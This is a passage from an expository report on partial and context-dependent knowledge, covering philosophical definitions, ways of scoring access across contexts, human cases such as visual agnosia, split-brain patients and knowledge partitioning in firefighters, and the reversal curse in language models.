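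The remaining rule, Schwitzgebel's, is that to believe something is to match a stereotype "to an appropriate degree and in appropriate respects". The more of the typical dispositions a person has, and the more central they are, the more appropriate it is to say the person believes it. No single disposition is necessary or sufficient. Elga and Rayo similarly require a "sufficient portion" of the dispositions. Both proposals concern belief, but we can extend them to knowledge by requiring that the belief also be true and well grounded.

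Under this rule, whether Jack knows depends on who is asking. A postman could reasonably say that he does, while a visitor standing outside 23-H could reasonably say that he doesn't. Schwitzgebel mentions that people can often recognise a fact they can't recall unaided, as he finds with the surnames of people he knew at college, and that such a familiar pattern seems less puzzling than an unusual one. The rule is the most sensible of the three, but only because it leaves the speaker to judge which dispositions matter most. Schwitzgebel accepts this, and thinks it makes talk of belief more useful.

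### Comparing widths

We can also compare two people's access without deciding whether either of them knows. The following definition is this report's own construction, based on Elga and Rayo's access tables:

One subject has wider access to a fact than another if the first can use the fact in every context where the second can, and in at least one more.

By this definition, the caretaker has wider access than either Jack or Tom. Neither Jack nor Tom has wider access than the other, because each can do something the other can't. Mathematicians call this a partial ordering, since it leaves some pairs unranked.

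Lewis gives a similar case in a footnote about evidence. Fred and Ted both know that Possum the cat is not in the study. Ted has looked in the desk drawers but not the file drawers, and Fred has looked in the file drawers but not the desk. Lewis says that Fred's knowledge is better in one way and Ted's in another. He compares the possibilities they have ruled out, whereas the definition above compares the contexts in which they can use a fact. In both cases, there may be no answer to whose knowledge is better overall.

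Suppose that A and B differ in the way that Jack and Tom do, and that we are interested in four contexts:

| Context of use | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Redirect a letter addressed to Beatrice Ogden | Yes | No |
| 2. Say whether Beatrice Ogden lives in 23-H | Yes | Yes |
| 3. Greet the tenant of 23-H by name | No | Yes |
| 4. Write the tenant's name on a repair form for 23-H | No | Yes |

If we want a single number, we have to give each context a weight. Let the weights *w*₁ to *w*₄ add up to 1, and let each *a* be 1 if the subject has access in that context and 0 if not. Then

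> width = *w*₁*a*₁ + *w*₂*a*₂ + *w*₃*a*₃ + *w*₄*a*₄.

If all four contexts count equally, A scores 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.50 and B scores 0.75. But suppose letters make up 70 per cent of the occasions when anyone needs the fact, and the other contexts 10 per cent each. Then A scores 0.70 + 0.10 = 0.80 and B scores 0.30. Context 2 adds the same amount to both scores, so A scores higher whenever *w*₁ is greater than *w*₃ + *w*₄. If the last three contexts have equal weights, A scores higher than B when letters make up more than 40 per cent of use.

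When the weights are frequencies, A's score means that A will have the fact available on 80 per cent of the occasions that call for it. This is useful to know if we are choosing someone to sort the post. But frequency weights count a rare occasion for little even though it can matter a great deal, as when a neighbour needs to call Ogden by name through her door because the building is on fire.

The caretaker can do everything that Jack can, so no choice of weights could put Jack ahead. If the partial ordering leaves two people unranked, we can put either one ahead by giving enough weight to a context that only that person can handle. The partial ordering therefore contains exactly the comparisons that no choice of weights could reverse.

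### Counting, guessing and effort

The scores also depend on how we divide up the contexts. Greeting the tenant and filling in the form both require getting from the apartment number to the name, so they would probably share a row in an access table. If we merge them and count the three remaining contexts equally, A and B tie at two thirds. If we instead keep those two separate and split the first context into letters, parcels and delivery notes, A has access in four contexts out of six and B in three, though neither of them has changed. The partial ordering is more robust, because splitting a context can change it only if someone has access in one part and not in another.

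Whoever writes a test decides which contexts to leave out, so a fixed list of questions can reveal only the knowledge its designers chose to ask about. Giordano and Razniewski (2026) call this availability bias in *Beyond Questions*. They instead asked 20 language models for everything they knew about a topic and compared the answers with Wikipedia and other web pages. This reduces the bias, but a request for everything one knows is also a particular context, and Jack might say a good deal about his building without mentioning Beatrice Ogden.

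A further problem is guessing. Context 2 calls for a yes or no, so a person with no idea will be right about half the time. Suppose that a subject can use the fact on a proportion *a* of trials, and otherwise guesses evenly among *k* possible answers. The proportion of correct answers, *r*, will be *a* + (1 − *a*)/*k*, so

> *a* = (*kr* − 1)/(*k* − 1).

If someone is right 80 per cent of the time, the formula gives 0.6 with two options and about 0.73 with four. It assumes that people who can't recall the answer have no idea, so it gives too much credit to someone who remembers only that the name is Scandinavian and can rule out half the options. It also requires repeated trials. We can ask a language model the same question a hundred times in separate conversations, but Jack would soon learn the name.

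The score also depends on how long a subject has to use the fact. Elga and Rayo define access as immediate availability, but do not say how many seconds this allows. Suppose that Ruth can use a fact in two of four contexts within two seconds, and never in the other two. Sam can use it in only one context within two seconds, but in all four within a minute. If the contexts have equal weights, a two-second limit gives Ruth 0.50 and Sam 0.25, while a one-minute limit gives Ruth 0.50 and Sam 1.00. It seems best to report the time limit with the score, or to report scores for several limits.

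Extra effort may also change what a subject is willing to say. Giordano and Razniewski ran Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 at different levels of reasoning effort. It produced 17.2 per cent of the reference facts at the lowest level and 30.6 per cent at the highest. But it gave no facts for 90 of the 500 topics at the lowest level, compared with 15 at the highest, and the reference texts supported a smaller share of what it produced at high effort. Giordano and Razniewski conclude that effort mainly made the model more willing to assert things. For GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, effort made little difference.

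If we want to predict behaviour, it is reasonable to count answers that a subject works out on the spot. Elga and Rayo do this, treating a quick enough answer as access whether or not the subject had it stored. If we want to find out what is in memory, we should test facts that nobody could work out, such as a neighbour's name, rather than facts like 17 × 23 = 391. We should also exclude contexts that supply the answer, such as standing at a door with the neighbour's name on it.

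### Measures for language models

One way to measure how well a language model knows a fact is to look at how it spreads its probabilities over the possible answers. *Measuring and Modifying Factual Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2023) tests two such measures: entropy, which is high when the probabilities are evenly spread, and KL-divergence, which compares one set of probabilities with another. The experimenters trained BERT and T5 on sentences with increasing amounts of information removed, so they knew which facts each model should know better. The two measures identified the better-known fact more accurately than methods based on ranking the answers, by more than 20 per cent for BERT and more than 35 per cent for T5.

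But two models can have about the same entropy and still differ in an important way. Suppose that one model gives three answers with probabilities 0.45, 0.45 and 0.1, and another gives them with probabilities 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out in *KScope* that both have an entropy of about 1.37, although the first model is split mainly between two answers and the second favours one. They therefore sort a model's knowledge of a question into five categories, based on how consistent its answers are and whether they include the right one: consistent and correct, conflicting but including the correct answer, absent, conflicting and wrong, and consistent and wrong.

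To place a model in one of these categories, they write 20 paraphrases of a question, collect 100 answers, and apply a series of statistical tests:

1. If significantly more than half of the answers are invalid, for example because the model refuses to choose, its knowledge is absent.
2. If the valid answers don't differ significantly from even guessing, its knowledge is also absent.
3. Otherwise, a further test removes the answers that are clearly less common than the rest, until two remain.
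4. If one of these two is significantly more common than the other, the model's knowledge is consistent. If not, it is conflicting.

Xiao and colleagues applied this to nine models on four sets of questions, two of them medical. Consistent answers, right or wrong, were more common than conflicting ones, and when a model's answers conflicted, the right one was usually among them. They also tested the models with a passage containing the answer, and kept those results separate from the models' answers from memory. With the passage, every model gave consistent, correct answers more often.

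KScope handles guessing better than a raw score does and distinguishes a model that has no idea from one that is consistently wrong. But it doesn't measure how widely a fact is known, because its paraphrases all ask for the same thing. If we applied the scheme to Jack, it would class his knowledge as absent when we asked who lives in 23-H, however we worded the question, and as consistent and correct when we asked where Beatrice Ogden lives. Each result could fill one row of an access table. The scheme also pools the answers to all the paraphrases. A model that is always right with ten of the wordings and always gives the same wrong answer with the other ten would look the same as one that wavers between those two answers on every wording.

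*Inside-Out* (2025) defines a "knowledge degree" for a fact by combining a model's scores on different questions about it. For each question, it pairs every correct answer with every plausible wrong one, and the score is the share of pairs in which the model rates the correct answer higher. If there are two correct wordings and three wrong answers, there are six pairs, and a model that gets five of them right scores 5/6. A model has "perfect knowledge" only if it ranks every pair correctly for every question, which is a version of the every-context rule. Ranking answers at random would get about half the pairs right, so a degree of 0.5 does not mean that the model half knows the fact.

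### Whose weights?

The most serious objection to a numerical degree of knowledge is that the weights reflect the interests of whoever is measuring. A and B swap ranks when we count letters more heavily instead of counting all contexts equally, though neither has changed. How well someone knows a fact should surely depend on that person and the fact, not on what a postman needs.

0.80 is the width of A's access for someone who mostly deals with letters, which is a good reason not to call it the degree to which A knows who lives in 23-H. A number like this can still be useful, just as a cost-of-living index is useful although it depends on whose shopping it tracks. Lewis thought even plain statements about what people know were only a "handy but humble approximation", which we use because the full details are so hard to give.

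We can also report the full profile, a list of the subject's access in each context, instead of a single number. Schwitzgebel takes this view of belief. He thinks that once we have described all of a person's relevant dispositions, it is a mistake to ask what the person really believes. A profile also lets people with different interests use the same results. Giordano and Razniewski give Gemini 3 Flash a higher combined score than Gemini 3.1 Pro, 0.452 to 0.390. But they also report that the reference texts supported 64.0 per cent of what Flash produced and 88.7 per cent of what Pro produced, while Flash covered 34.9 per cent of the reference facts and Pro covered 25.0 per cent. These figures show that Pro is the better choice for someone who would rather miss a fact than be misled.

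Our interests also affect which contexts we put in the profile, but this matters less than their effect on the weights. If one observer has tested Jack with letters and another with greetings, they can combine their lists without either retracting anything. But they cannot both be using the same scale if one gives letters a weight of 0.70 and the other gives them 0.25.

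## Human evidence: knowledge confined to one task or setting

Philosophers can give an invented person like Jack whatever pattern of access to knowledge they need, but psychologists and neurologists have found real people whose access is just as uneven. Some of their experiments also provide evidence about the causes.

A person may have stored a fact and lack only a cue to recall it, as Jack seems to when he hears the apartment number. A reminder should then help. A reminder should do little good if separate parts of the mind hold separate information that they cannot pass on. Or the person may have two conflicting bodies of information, and give a confident answer in one setting and the opposite answer in another. These explanations can combine, and telling them apart often takes a further experiment.

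### Using a shape without seeing it

Carbon monoxide from a badly vented water heater nearly killed the card-posting patient D.F. in 1988, when she was 34. Lack of oxygen damaged her brain and left her with visual form agnosia, an inability to recognise things by their shape. She still sees colours and textures fairly well, but she can't visually distinguish a square block from an oblong one with the same surface area.

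David Milner, Melvyn Goodale and their colleagues tested D.F. with a slot in an upright disc, which they set at various angles. *How do the two visual streams interact with each other?* describes the results. D.F.'s reports of the angle had little or no connection with the real one, but she had no difficulty reaching out to put her hand or a card through the slot. Video recordings showed her hand starting to turn the right way as soon as it left its starting position, so she wasn't finding the angle by bumping into the disc. Her problem wasn't just with words, because she also couldn't hold a plaque at the same angle as the slot when the researchers asked her to do so while keeping her arm still.

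Goodale, Milner and colleagues concluded in *A neurological dissociation between perceiving objects and grasping them* (1991) that the brain uses different systems to perceive an object's shape and to guide the hand towards it. In 1992, Goodale and Milner linked these systems to two pathways from the early visual areas. The ventral stream, which runs to the lower part of the temporal lobe, supports perception, and the dorsal stream, which runs to the back of the parietal lobe, guides movement. D.F.'s worst damage is in the ventral stream. Some patients with damage to the dorsal stream perceive objects fairly well but reach for them badly, so it is hard to argue that D.F. can post the card simply because posting is easier than describing.

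Whitwell, Milner and Goodale (2014), in *The Two Visual Systems Hypothesis*, defend this explanation but accept that D.F. is a less clear case than she first seemed. She also has damage in her dorsal stream, and reaches badly for things at the edge of her vision. Marc Himmelbach and colleagues compared her earlier results with those of 20 people her age and found that she was slightly worse at posting the card. Across several studies of her grasping, Whitwell and colleagues found that she adjusted her grip to the width of a block, but less than other people do. Yet when she tried to show the width with her finger and thumb, without reaching for the block, she did no better than chance. So she is somewhat impaired at using shape in action, but far more impaired at perceiving it.

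Thomas Schenk raised a more serious doubt. He used a mirror to make a block appear where there was nothing to touch, and D.F. stopped adjusting her grip to its width. He suggested that she normally relies on what she feels when she grasps an object to correct her next attempt. Whitwell and colleagues tested this by putting a real block behind the mirror. Its width never changed, so she could not learn the visible block's width by touch, but she adjusted her grip to the visible block again. They also asked her to show a block's width and let her pick it up straight after each attempt, but this did not improve her estimates. In their view, people who reach for something they can't touch are only miming a grasp, and to do that they need to have perceived the object. People without brain damage also grasp differently when there is nothing to touch, which is consistent with this view.

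D.F. also loses the information quickly. If an experimenter shows her a block and takes it away, two seconds later she can no longer show how she would have picked it up. Other people can still do this after thirty seconds. Poor memory does not explain this, since she opens her hand wider for an imaginary orange than for an imaginary strawberry. The limit may not apply to every movement. Constanze Hesse and Schenk argued in 2014, from further tests of D.F., that delayed actions do not always need the ventral stream.

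It seems better to say that D.F.'s brain has information about the angle of the slot but that she doesn't know the angle. Something in her brain must register it, since her hand turns to match whatever angle the experimenter chooses, and this might be enough for knowledge under the one-context rule that Lewis tentatively adopted. But she can use the angle for little except the movement she is making. She can't say what it is or hold up a plaque to show it, so she has hardly any of the dispositions we would expect of someone who believes that the slot is upright. A missing cue can't explain her failure, because she is looking at the slot when she gives the wrong answer.

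Chris Dijkerman and Milner reported in 1997, however, that she could copy the slope of a line fairly well, and that she said she did this by imagining herself tracing it. If her explanation is right, she can use an imagined movement to get some of the information that she can't access directly.

### One hemisphere and the other

Surgeons sometimes treat severe epilepsy by cutting the corpus callosum, the bundle of fibres that joins the two hemispheres of the brain. Each hemisphere receives visual information from the opposite side of the point where a person is looking, and mainly controls the opposite hand. In most people, speech depends on the left hemisphere.

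In experiments that Roger Sperry, Michael Gazzaniga and others began in the 1960s, "split-brain" patients looked at a central point while a picture appeared on the left. They said they had seen nothing, but could pick out the matching object with the left hand. *Split-Brain* (de Haan, Corballis and colleagues, 2020) describes a patient called Joe who saw the word "Texas" on his left and drew a cowboy hat with his left hand, but had no idea why. In an example from *No disconnection syndrome after near-complete callosotomy* (Bekir, Hopf and colleagues, 2025), a patient shown "hot" on the left and "dog" on the right says "dog" but draws a fire with the left hand, and never mentions a hot dog.

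The usual explanation is that each hemisphere has information that the other lacks. In another experiment, a digit appeared on Joe's left, and he guessed aloud what it was while his left hand pointed up or down to mean "higher" or "lower", until he reached the right answer. This could mean that his right hemisphere knew the digit and was helping his left hemisphere to guess. De Haan and colleagues, who include researchers on both sides of the dispute, point out that Joe may instead have known the digit and had trouble finding the word for it, which would make him more like Jack.

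Other findings also suggest that the division is incomplete. When a flash appears anywhere in their field of view, split-brain patients can report that it appeared and where, in words or with either hand. They can also say whether two sloping lines on opposite sides would meet if extended. Early patients who said they had seen "nothing" may have meant that they could not tell what had appeared.

Pinto and colleagues (2017), in *Split brain*, tested two patients who, like those in older studies, could not compare pictures on opposite sides of the visual field. But contrary to the textbook description, they could respond to things on either side with either hand or in speech. One patient was better at matching pictures with pictures on the left and pictures with words on the right, whichever way he responded. If this is typical, what a patient can do depends on the side where something appears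 and the kind of judgement it calls for, but depends little on whether he answers by speaking or pointing.

Bekir and colleagues did not find this in three new patients with a completely cut corpus callosum. They compared trials that one hemisphere could handle alone with trials in which information had to cross between the hemispheres. In the touch test, for instance, the experimenter touched a patient's finger, and the patient had to show its position with the same hand or the other one. The table gives the number of correct answers.

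| Test | Patient | One hemisphere is enough | Information must cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Say how many fingers the experimenter is holding up to one side | NR | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| | TJ | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Show which part of the hand the experimenter touched | NR | 7 of 8 | 3 of 8 |
| | TJ | 26 of 26 | 4 of 30 |
| | LJ | 3 of 4 | 0 of 3 |
| Name an object by touch | NR | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| | TJ | 6 of 6 | 0 of 1 |
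| | LJ | 4 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

TJ's scores on the touch test are hard to explain as guessing, since guessing among four fingers would have got her seven or eight of the thirty right. She had to name something in her left hand on only one trial, because she insisted that she could feel nothing there, although she had used that hand to show accurately where the experimenter touched it.

Many of the other counts are too small to support firm conclusions. Bekir and colleagues count NR's three correct names out of five as no better than chance, because they assume that he had a one-in-five chance of guessing each object. But someone who didn't know which five objects to expect would rarely guess even one. NR also copied patterns with coloured blocks equally well with both hands, while TJ did this easily with her left hand but could not do it with her right, which she blamed on her eyesight.

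Part of the disagreement is about what produces the remaining unity. Surgeons leave several deeper connections between the hemispheres uncut, and these might carry some information. Each hemisphere also has some control over the arm on its own side. Bekir and colleagues favour cross-cueing, in which one hemisphere picks up signals from movements the other produces, such as a slight turn of the eyes. Joe's pointing hand was an obvious case. A patient with many years of practice might cross-cue so subtly that nobody notices.

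Time since surgery may explain part of the conflict. The new patients were tested between six months and three years after their operations, whereas many of the well-known patients had lived with a split brain for far longer. The philosopher Lizzie Schechter notes in *Action unity of consciousness* (2025) that one of the two typical kinds of split-brain behaviour tends to become rarer and milder over the years. Another recent study, *Visual integration across fixation*, suggests that the kind of processing matters too. Its patient could combine information from the two sides deliberately but not automatically, and did not notice when the automatic process failed.

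A small part of the corpus callosum may be enough to prevent the division. A fourth patient of Bekir and colleagues, BT, kept about a centimetre of it. They expected his hemispheres to share what he saw but not what he felt. Six years after surgery, he showed no sign of division in any test, and located all ten touches correctly even when he had to respond with the other hand. Patients with a similar remnant have done worse when tested within months of surgery, so BT's brain may have reorganised to use the remaining fibres.

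It is unclear how to describe a split-brain patient's knowledge because we don't know how many knowers there are. If there are two, one knows what the word on the left was and the other doesn't, so there is no partial knowledge to explain. If there is one, he knows the word for drawing but not for speaking. De Haan and colleagues conclude that the evidence doesn't yet establish whether consciousness is unified or divided in these patients, and that the answer may lie in between. We can complete a patient's access table without resolving this question, as long as we test each response separately.

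### Steering left to turn right

The cyclists who steer left to turn right, but would say they do the opposite, have no brain damage. They have to lean right before they can turn right, and steering left is the quickest way to start leaning. The wheels move left from under the rider, whose weight then falls to the right. Cyclist's *Counter intelligence* describes a way to feel this, taken from the physicist Joel Fajans. While coasting downhill at a brisk pace, the rider lets go with the left hand and rests only the open right palm on the bar. An open palm can push but not pull, so the rider can turn the front wheel only to the left, yet a gentle push sends the bicycle to the right.

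Cycling Weekly's *Does this video prove that most people don't know how bikes work?* predicts that most people would say you turn a bike left by turning the handlebars left. This is a plausible guess, not a survey result. Motorcycles steer the same way, and the mistake could be dangerous on one. In a doctoral thesis on whether motorcyclists' ignorance of how their bikes steer contributes to collisions, Rodney Shephard warns that a rider who has to swerve suddenly may panic and make the wrong first movement.

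The cyclist has false information about steering that guides speech, but it is doubtful that true information about steering guides the hands. D.F.'s brain has to register the angle of the slot because the angle varies. A right turn always begins with a left one, so a rider could acquire the habit of pushing on one side of the bar without any part of the mind representing that fact. An access table would list the fact as available for riding whether or not the rider's mind represents it, which is a reason to be careful about reading a table as a list of what someone has stored. Cyclists can also learn the fact by paying attention to their own hands, whereas D.F. can't learn to see the slot's angle by paying attention to it.

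### Opposite predictions about the same fire

Experts can contradict themselves in words, too. Bushfires tend to spread uphill and downwind. When the wind blows down a slope, these tendencies oppose each other, and the fire goes uphill in a light wind and downhill in a strong one. Lewandowsky and Kirsner (2000), in *Knowledge partitioning*, asked experienced firefighters to predict how fires would spread. The firefighters were usually accurate, but made large errors when the wind blew downhill.

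In a second experiment, Lewandowsky and Kirsner varied the purpose of the fire. Firefighters sometimes light a "back-burn" in the path of an advancing fire to use up its fuel. When a fire was presented as a back-burn, the experts expected it to spread uphill against the wind. When a fire with the same slope and wind was presented as one to be controlled, they expected it to spread downhill, even though a fire's purpose has no physical effect on where it spreads. Novices did not show this effect.

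The experts probably acquired the habit from experience. Firefighters light back-burns only in light winds, when the slope matters more, and most of the fires they have to control occur in stronger winds. So it is usually sensible to think about the slope when lighting a back-burn and about the wind when controlling a fire. The habit misleads them only when someone gives them an unusual combination of task and wind.

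Where Jack draws a blank, the experts make a prediction, and they are confident enough in each one to act on it. They resemble the hypothetical witness who describes one suspect to the sketch artist and picks another from the line-up. We can't say whether such an expert knows that this fire will spread uphill without specifying what purpose he thinks the fire serves.

Stephan Lewandowsky, Michael Kalish and S. K. Ngang reproduced the effect in 2002 with people who had no experience of fires. The participants learned how the speed of a fire depends on a downhill wind. As the wind gets stronger, an uphill fire slows down until wind and slope balance, then it runs downhill faster and faster. A graph of speed against wind is therefore U-shaped. During training, most light winds came with the label "back-burn" and most strong ones with "to be controlled".

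The researchers then switched the labels. Participants who saw a strong wind labelled "back-burn" continued the falling half of the curve, and their answers closely resembled those of a control group who had learned only that half. They had also learned that the speed rises again, and used this as soon as the label changed, but it had no visible effect on their answers under the "back-burn" label.

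Later experiments in the same laboratory used shapes instead of fires, which makes the logic easier to see. Some participants sorted rectangles into two categories, A and B, according to the difference *d* between height and width. A rectangle belonged to A if *d* lay between a lower limit *L* and an upper limit *U*, and to B otherwise. In training, all the rectangles near the upper limit were one colour, say red, and all those near the lower limit were green. Participants could ignore the colours and learn both limits, or they could learn one limit for each colour:

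| | Ignores colour | Red rectangle, one limit per colour | Green rectangle, one limit per colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| *d* below *L* | B | A | B |
| *d* between *L* and *U* | A | A | A |
| *d* above *U* | B | B | A |

Someone who has learned one limit per colour will therefore put the same very tall rectangle in B if it is red and in A if it is green. Of 100 participants who learned to sort various shapes well enough to be included, 14 did this consistently. Another 17 did it with one colour only, 58 ignored the colours, and 11 followed no clear pattern. There was no sign of the effect when the task was easy to learn. In the earlier experiments reported in *Context gated knowledge partitioning in categorization* (2003), about a third of the participants divided their knowledge completely.

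*Population of Linear Experts* (2004) explains these results with the theory that people divide up any task that is complex enough. They learn several straight lines instead of one complicated curve, and use the context to help them choose a line. The lines may contradict one another without causing trouble, since people rarely apply two of them to the same case.

These experiments do not prove that people store the lines separately. In the sorting task, a person might have a single, consistent rule that mentions colour, such as "if it is red, check the upper limit, and if it is green, check the lower one". This rule fits everything the participants saw in training. Colour did not matter, but they had no evidence of that before the test, and they got no feedback during it. The objection is weaker against the experiment with fires, because the labels there did not always go with the same half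 of the curve. It is weakest against the experts, who can surely see, if they think about it, that lighting a fire on purpose does not change how it burns.

It may also be possible to connect the separate pieces of experts' knowledge. In *Expertise in the management of bushfires*, Lewandowsky, Dunn and colleagues (1997) found that visual aids in training helped people form a more unified picture of how fires behave. They also proposed a computer display that would make important factors, such as terrain, more noticeable.

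### A solution that needs a hint

Someone may fail to use information even when nothing competes with it. In experiments published by Mary Gick and Keith Holyoak in 1980, people tried to solve a problem about a patient with a stomach tumour. A strong ray would destroy the tumour but also the healthy tissue in its path, and a weak ray would harm neither. The best solution is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions, so that they are strong only where they meet. About one person in ten thinks of this unaided.

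Some of the participants had first read about a general who wanted to capture a fortress. Every road to it was mined so that a small group of soldiers could pass safely but an army could not. The general sent small groups along many roads at once, and they met at the fortress. In one experiment, participants memorised this story and two others, supposedly for a memory test, and then tried the tumour problem. Only 20 per cent found the solution. Of those told that one of the stories might help, 92 per cent found it.

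The hint didn't include which story to use, how to apply it, or anything about rays. So most of the people who failed without it must have had the information they needed, which is good evidence that they lacked a cue. But as with the word "dreamt", they still had some work to do after the cue. They had to work out how a general's plan applied to a tumour, so it would be too much to say that they already knew how to treat the patient.

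In 1983, Gick and Holyoak found that people were more likely to apply the stories to the tumour problem unprompted if they had read two such stories and compared them. Presumably the comparison led them to think about the plan separately from the soldiers. But in 1986, Rick Spencer and Robert Weisberg gave people the stories in an experiment and the tumour problem in a seemingly unrelated classroom exercise, and the benefit disappeared. Richard Catrambone and Holyoak later restored it by having people compare the stories in more detail. So the setting can act as a cue, and people can become less dependent on it by learning the principle more thoroughly.

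Some psychologists doubt that people are as bad at retrieving remote analogies outside the laboratory. Isabelle Blanchette and Kevin Dunbar studied newspaper articles about the 1995 referendum on Quebec's independence and found many analogies to subjects far from politics, such as family life and medicine. This shows that people can retrieve remote analogies without a hint. But newspapers print only the analogies that writers thought of, so the study couldn't count the useful ones they missed, as Gick and Holyoak's experiments did.

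### Words learned under water

A cue need not have anything to do with the fact it brings back. In 1975, Duncan Godden and Alan Baddeley asked 18 divers to learn lists of 36 unrelated words, either on the shore or about six metres under water. The divers then tried to recall the words in the same place or in the other one. These are the average numbers they recalled:

| | Recalled on land | Recalled under water |
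|---|---|---|
| Learned on land | 13.5 | 8.6 |
| Learned under water | 8.4 | 11.4 |

The divers remembered about four more words when they were tested where they had learned them. Moving between the shore and the water might have distracted them, so in a second experiment Godden and Baddeley made some divers go into the water and come back before a test on land. This made little difference. In 1980, they reported that the effect vanished when divers only had to recognise the words in a longer list. We should expect this if the surroundings help bring a word to mind, because seeing the word itself makes other help unnecessary.

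The diver study appears in most textbooks, but it was small, and when Jaap Murre repeated it in 2021 he did not find the effect. Other researchers have tested the idea by moving people from one room to another. In 1985, Armando Fernandez and Arthur Glenberg reported a series of experiments in which moving to a different room had no reliable effect. Steven Smith and Edward Vela combined the published studies in 2001 and found that staying in the same surroundings improved memory by an average of about a quarter of a standard deviation. The benefit was smaller when people had something better to rely on, such as connections between the words. So the effect is probably real but usually slight, and the divers' results make it look much larger than it is.

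Context also matters less for facts that people have known for a long time. In *When Burkina Faso does not prevent birds from flying backwards*, Lewandowsky distinguishes the memory of having read something from general knowledge. Remembering that a blog post gave Ouagadougou as the capital of Burkina Faso involves details of the occasion, which someone who has known the capital for years no longer needs. He advises readers who want to keep a fact to rehearse and use it in many different contexts. This would make the fact accessible in more contexts before they need it there.

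### Which parts of "I know that this is a fact"

In *A Theory of Implicit and Explicit Knowledge* (1999), Zoltan Dienes and Josef Perner explain why people can use some information without being able to report it. They start from a full statement of knowledge, such as "I know that it is a fact that this is a cat." This statement has five parts: a knower, the attitude of knowing, a particular thing, a property of that thing, and the fact that the thing really has the property. Dienes and Perner argue that a mind can represent some of these parts and leave the others implicit in how it uses the information. The more parts it represents, the more explicit the knowledge is.

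Suppose the word "butter" appears on a screen too briefly for anyone to notice, and people then recognise the word "bread" a little faster. On this account, they have represented the property of being the word "butter", but not that the thing on the screen had this property, so they can't report what was there. Someone may also represent that this is a cat without representing it as a fact, as opposed to a guess or part of a game. To say "I know that this is a cat", a person has to represent the property of being a cat, that this thing has it, that this is a fact, and that they know it.

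D.F. fits this account fairly well. Her brain needs the angle of whatever she is reaching for now in order to turn her hand. It doesn't need to represent that angle as a fact about the slot that was true a moment ago and may matter later. She would need more of the full statement to report the angle, or to mime the movement after a delay.

The account also fits some experiments on young children. In 1994, Wendy Clements and Perner told children a story about a mouse who leaves his cheese in one place and doesn't see someone move it. Many children of about three looked towards the place where the mouse would wrongly expect the cheese to be, but when the experimenter asked where he would go, they named the place where it really was. Ted Ruffman and colleagues wondered if the children were unsure of their answers, and in 2001 they let children bet counters on them. The children who looked at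 the correct place still bet heavily on the wrong one, so their glances were not a sign of doubt about what they said. Later attempts to repeat such experiments have had mixed results, and it is uncertain whether these glances reliably show what a child understands.

Dienes and Perner's account suggests that anyone who can report a fact should also be able to use it in less demanding ways. Patients with damage to the dorsal stream don't fit this, since they can describe an object but can't reach for it accurately. One could reply that the account applies only within a single system, and that these patients' reports and movements depend on different systems. But then we would need to know how the systems are divided to say what someone should be able to do.

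It also doesn't help with the bushfire experts. They can state each prediction, take it to be a fact about the fire, and would presumably say they knew it. Both predictions are fully explicit, yet they contradict each other.

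## Facts that language models store and fail to recall

Researchers can study a language model more closely than a person, because they can choose exactly what it reads during training and inspect its internal states. They have found that models, like Jack, can often use a fact in one direction but not the other.

A language model is a large mathematical function that takes in text and gives a probability to each possible next token, which is usually a word or part of a word. The probabilities depend on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. During training, a program shows the model a passage, compares its prediction with the actual next token, and changes the weights slightly to make that token more probable. After many passages that mention Berlin as the capital of Germany, the model will complete "The capital of Germany is" correctly. It learned this fact only through changes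 to its weights, which contain no list of facts to look up. This section is about which facts a model can produce from its weights alone, without searching the web or reading a document that contains the answer.

### From A to B but not back

In 2023, Lukas Berglund and colleagues reported that models trained on sentences of the form "A is B" often failed when given B and asked for A. They called this the reversal curse. A model trained on "Alice's husband is Bob" might be able to name Alice's husband but not Bob's wife.

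The model may fail at this because it has not learned the logical rule that if Bob is Alice's husband, then Alice is Bob's wife. The failure could also come from the order of the words in training. The model always predicts later text from earlier text, so the sentence trains it to produce "Bob" after "Alice" but never "Alice" after "Bob".

In *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) separated these explanations by training small models from scratch on invented families. They described some families in both directions ("A is the father of B" and "B is the son of A"), so that a model could learn how the two words are related. They described other families in only one direction and tested the models on those.

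Suppose a model has read that Carlo is the father of Luis, but never that Luis is anyone's son. It has to make an inference to answer "Who is the son of Carlo?", but Carlo still comes before Luis, as in the text it read. With suitable training, models answered more than 95 per cent of such questions correctly. They did much worse when Luis was in the question and Carlo was the answer, so they had learned what "father" and "son" imply but had difficulty with the reversed order. Training on text that ran both ways reduced this problem, and it did not appear in diffusion models, which don't have to write from left to right.

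The models could also apply the rule to people they had never read about, if the prompt supplied the first fact. This ability appeared quite suddenly as Zhu and colleagues added more families to the training text. With 10,000 families, describing each family in ten differently worded paragraphs instead of one raised accuracy on pairs such as father and son from 13.5 to 95 per cent. But models trained on 200,000 families could hardly use their general rule about fathers and sons on the families in their training text. Their accuracy on inferences that depended on remembering those families fell below 5 per cent.

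Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, show mathematically how the order of training could have this effect. In their simplified model, a question consists of a subject *s* and a relation *r*, such as "Alice" and "husband". The score of a possible answer *y* is

> score(*y*) = ½ W[*y*, *s*] + ½ W[*y*, *r*],

where W[*y*, *s*] is the strength of the link from *s* to *y*. Training on "Alice's husband is Bob" strengthens W[Bob, Alice]. To name Bob's wife, the model needs W[Alice, Bob] to be larger than the links from Bob to the other women. If every training sentence runs from wife to husband, these links all end up equal, so Alice scores no higher than anyone else's wife.

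Ma and colleagues' remedy is to add sentences such as "The name of Alice is Alice" to the training data. These sentences contain no information about who is married to whom, but they force the model to link each name to itself. Of the weights that fit the training sentences, training tends to find the smallest by a certain mathematical measure. Ma and colleagues prove that, once the extra sentences are included, the smallest weights also give Alice the highest score when the model is asked who Bob's wife is. They then tried this on a real model with a billion weights, and the share of reversed questions it answered correctly rose from almost zero to 50 per cent.

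The proof assumes that the model already represents "wife" as the exact opposite of "husband", and the real model still got half of the reversed questions wrong. Even so, the result makes it hard to argue that left-to-right training rules out reversal unless the model also sees the reversed sentences. The result does not show whether a repaired model stores one fact that it can recall in both directions or a separate fact for each direction.

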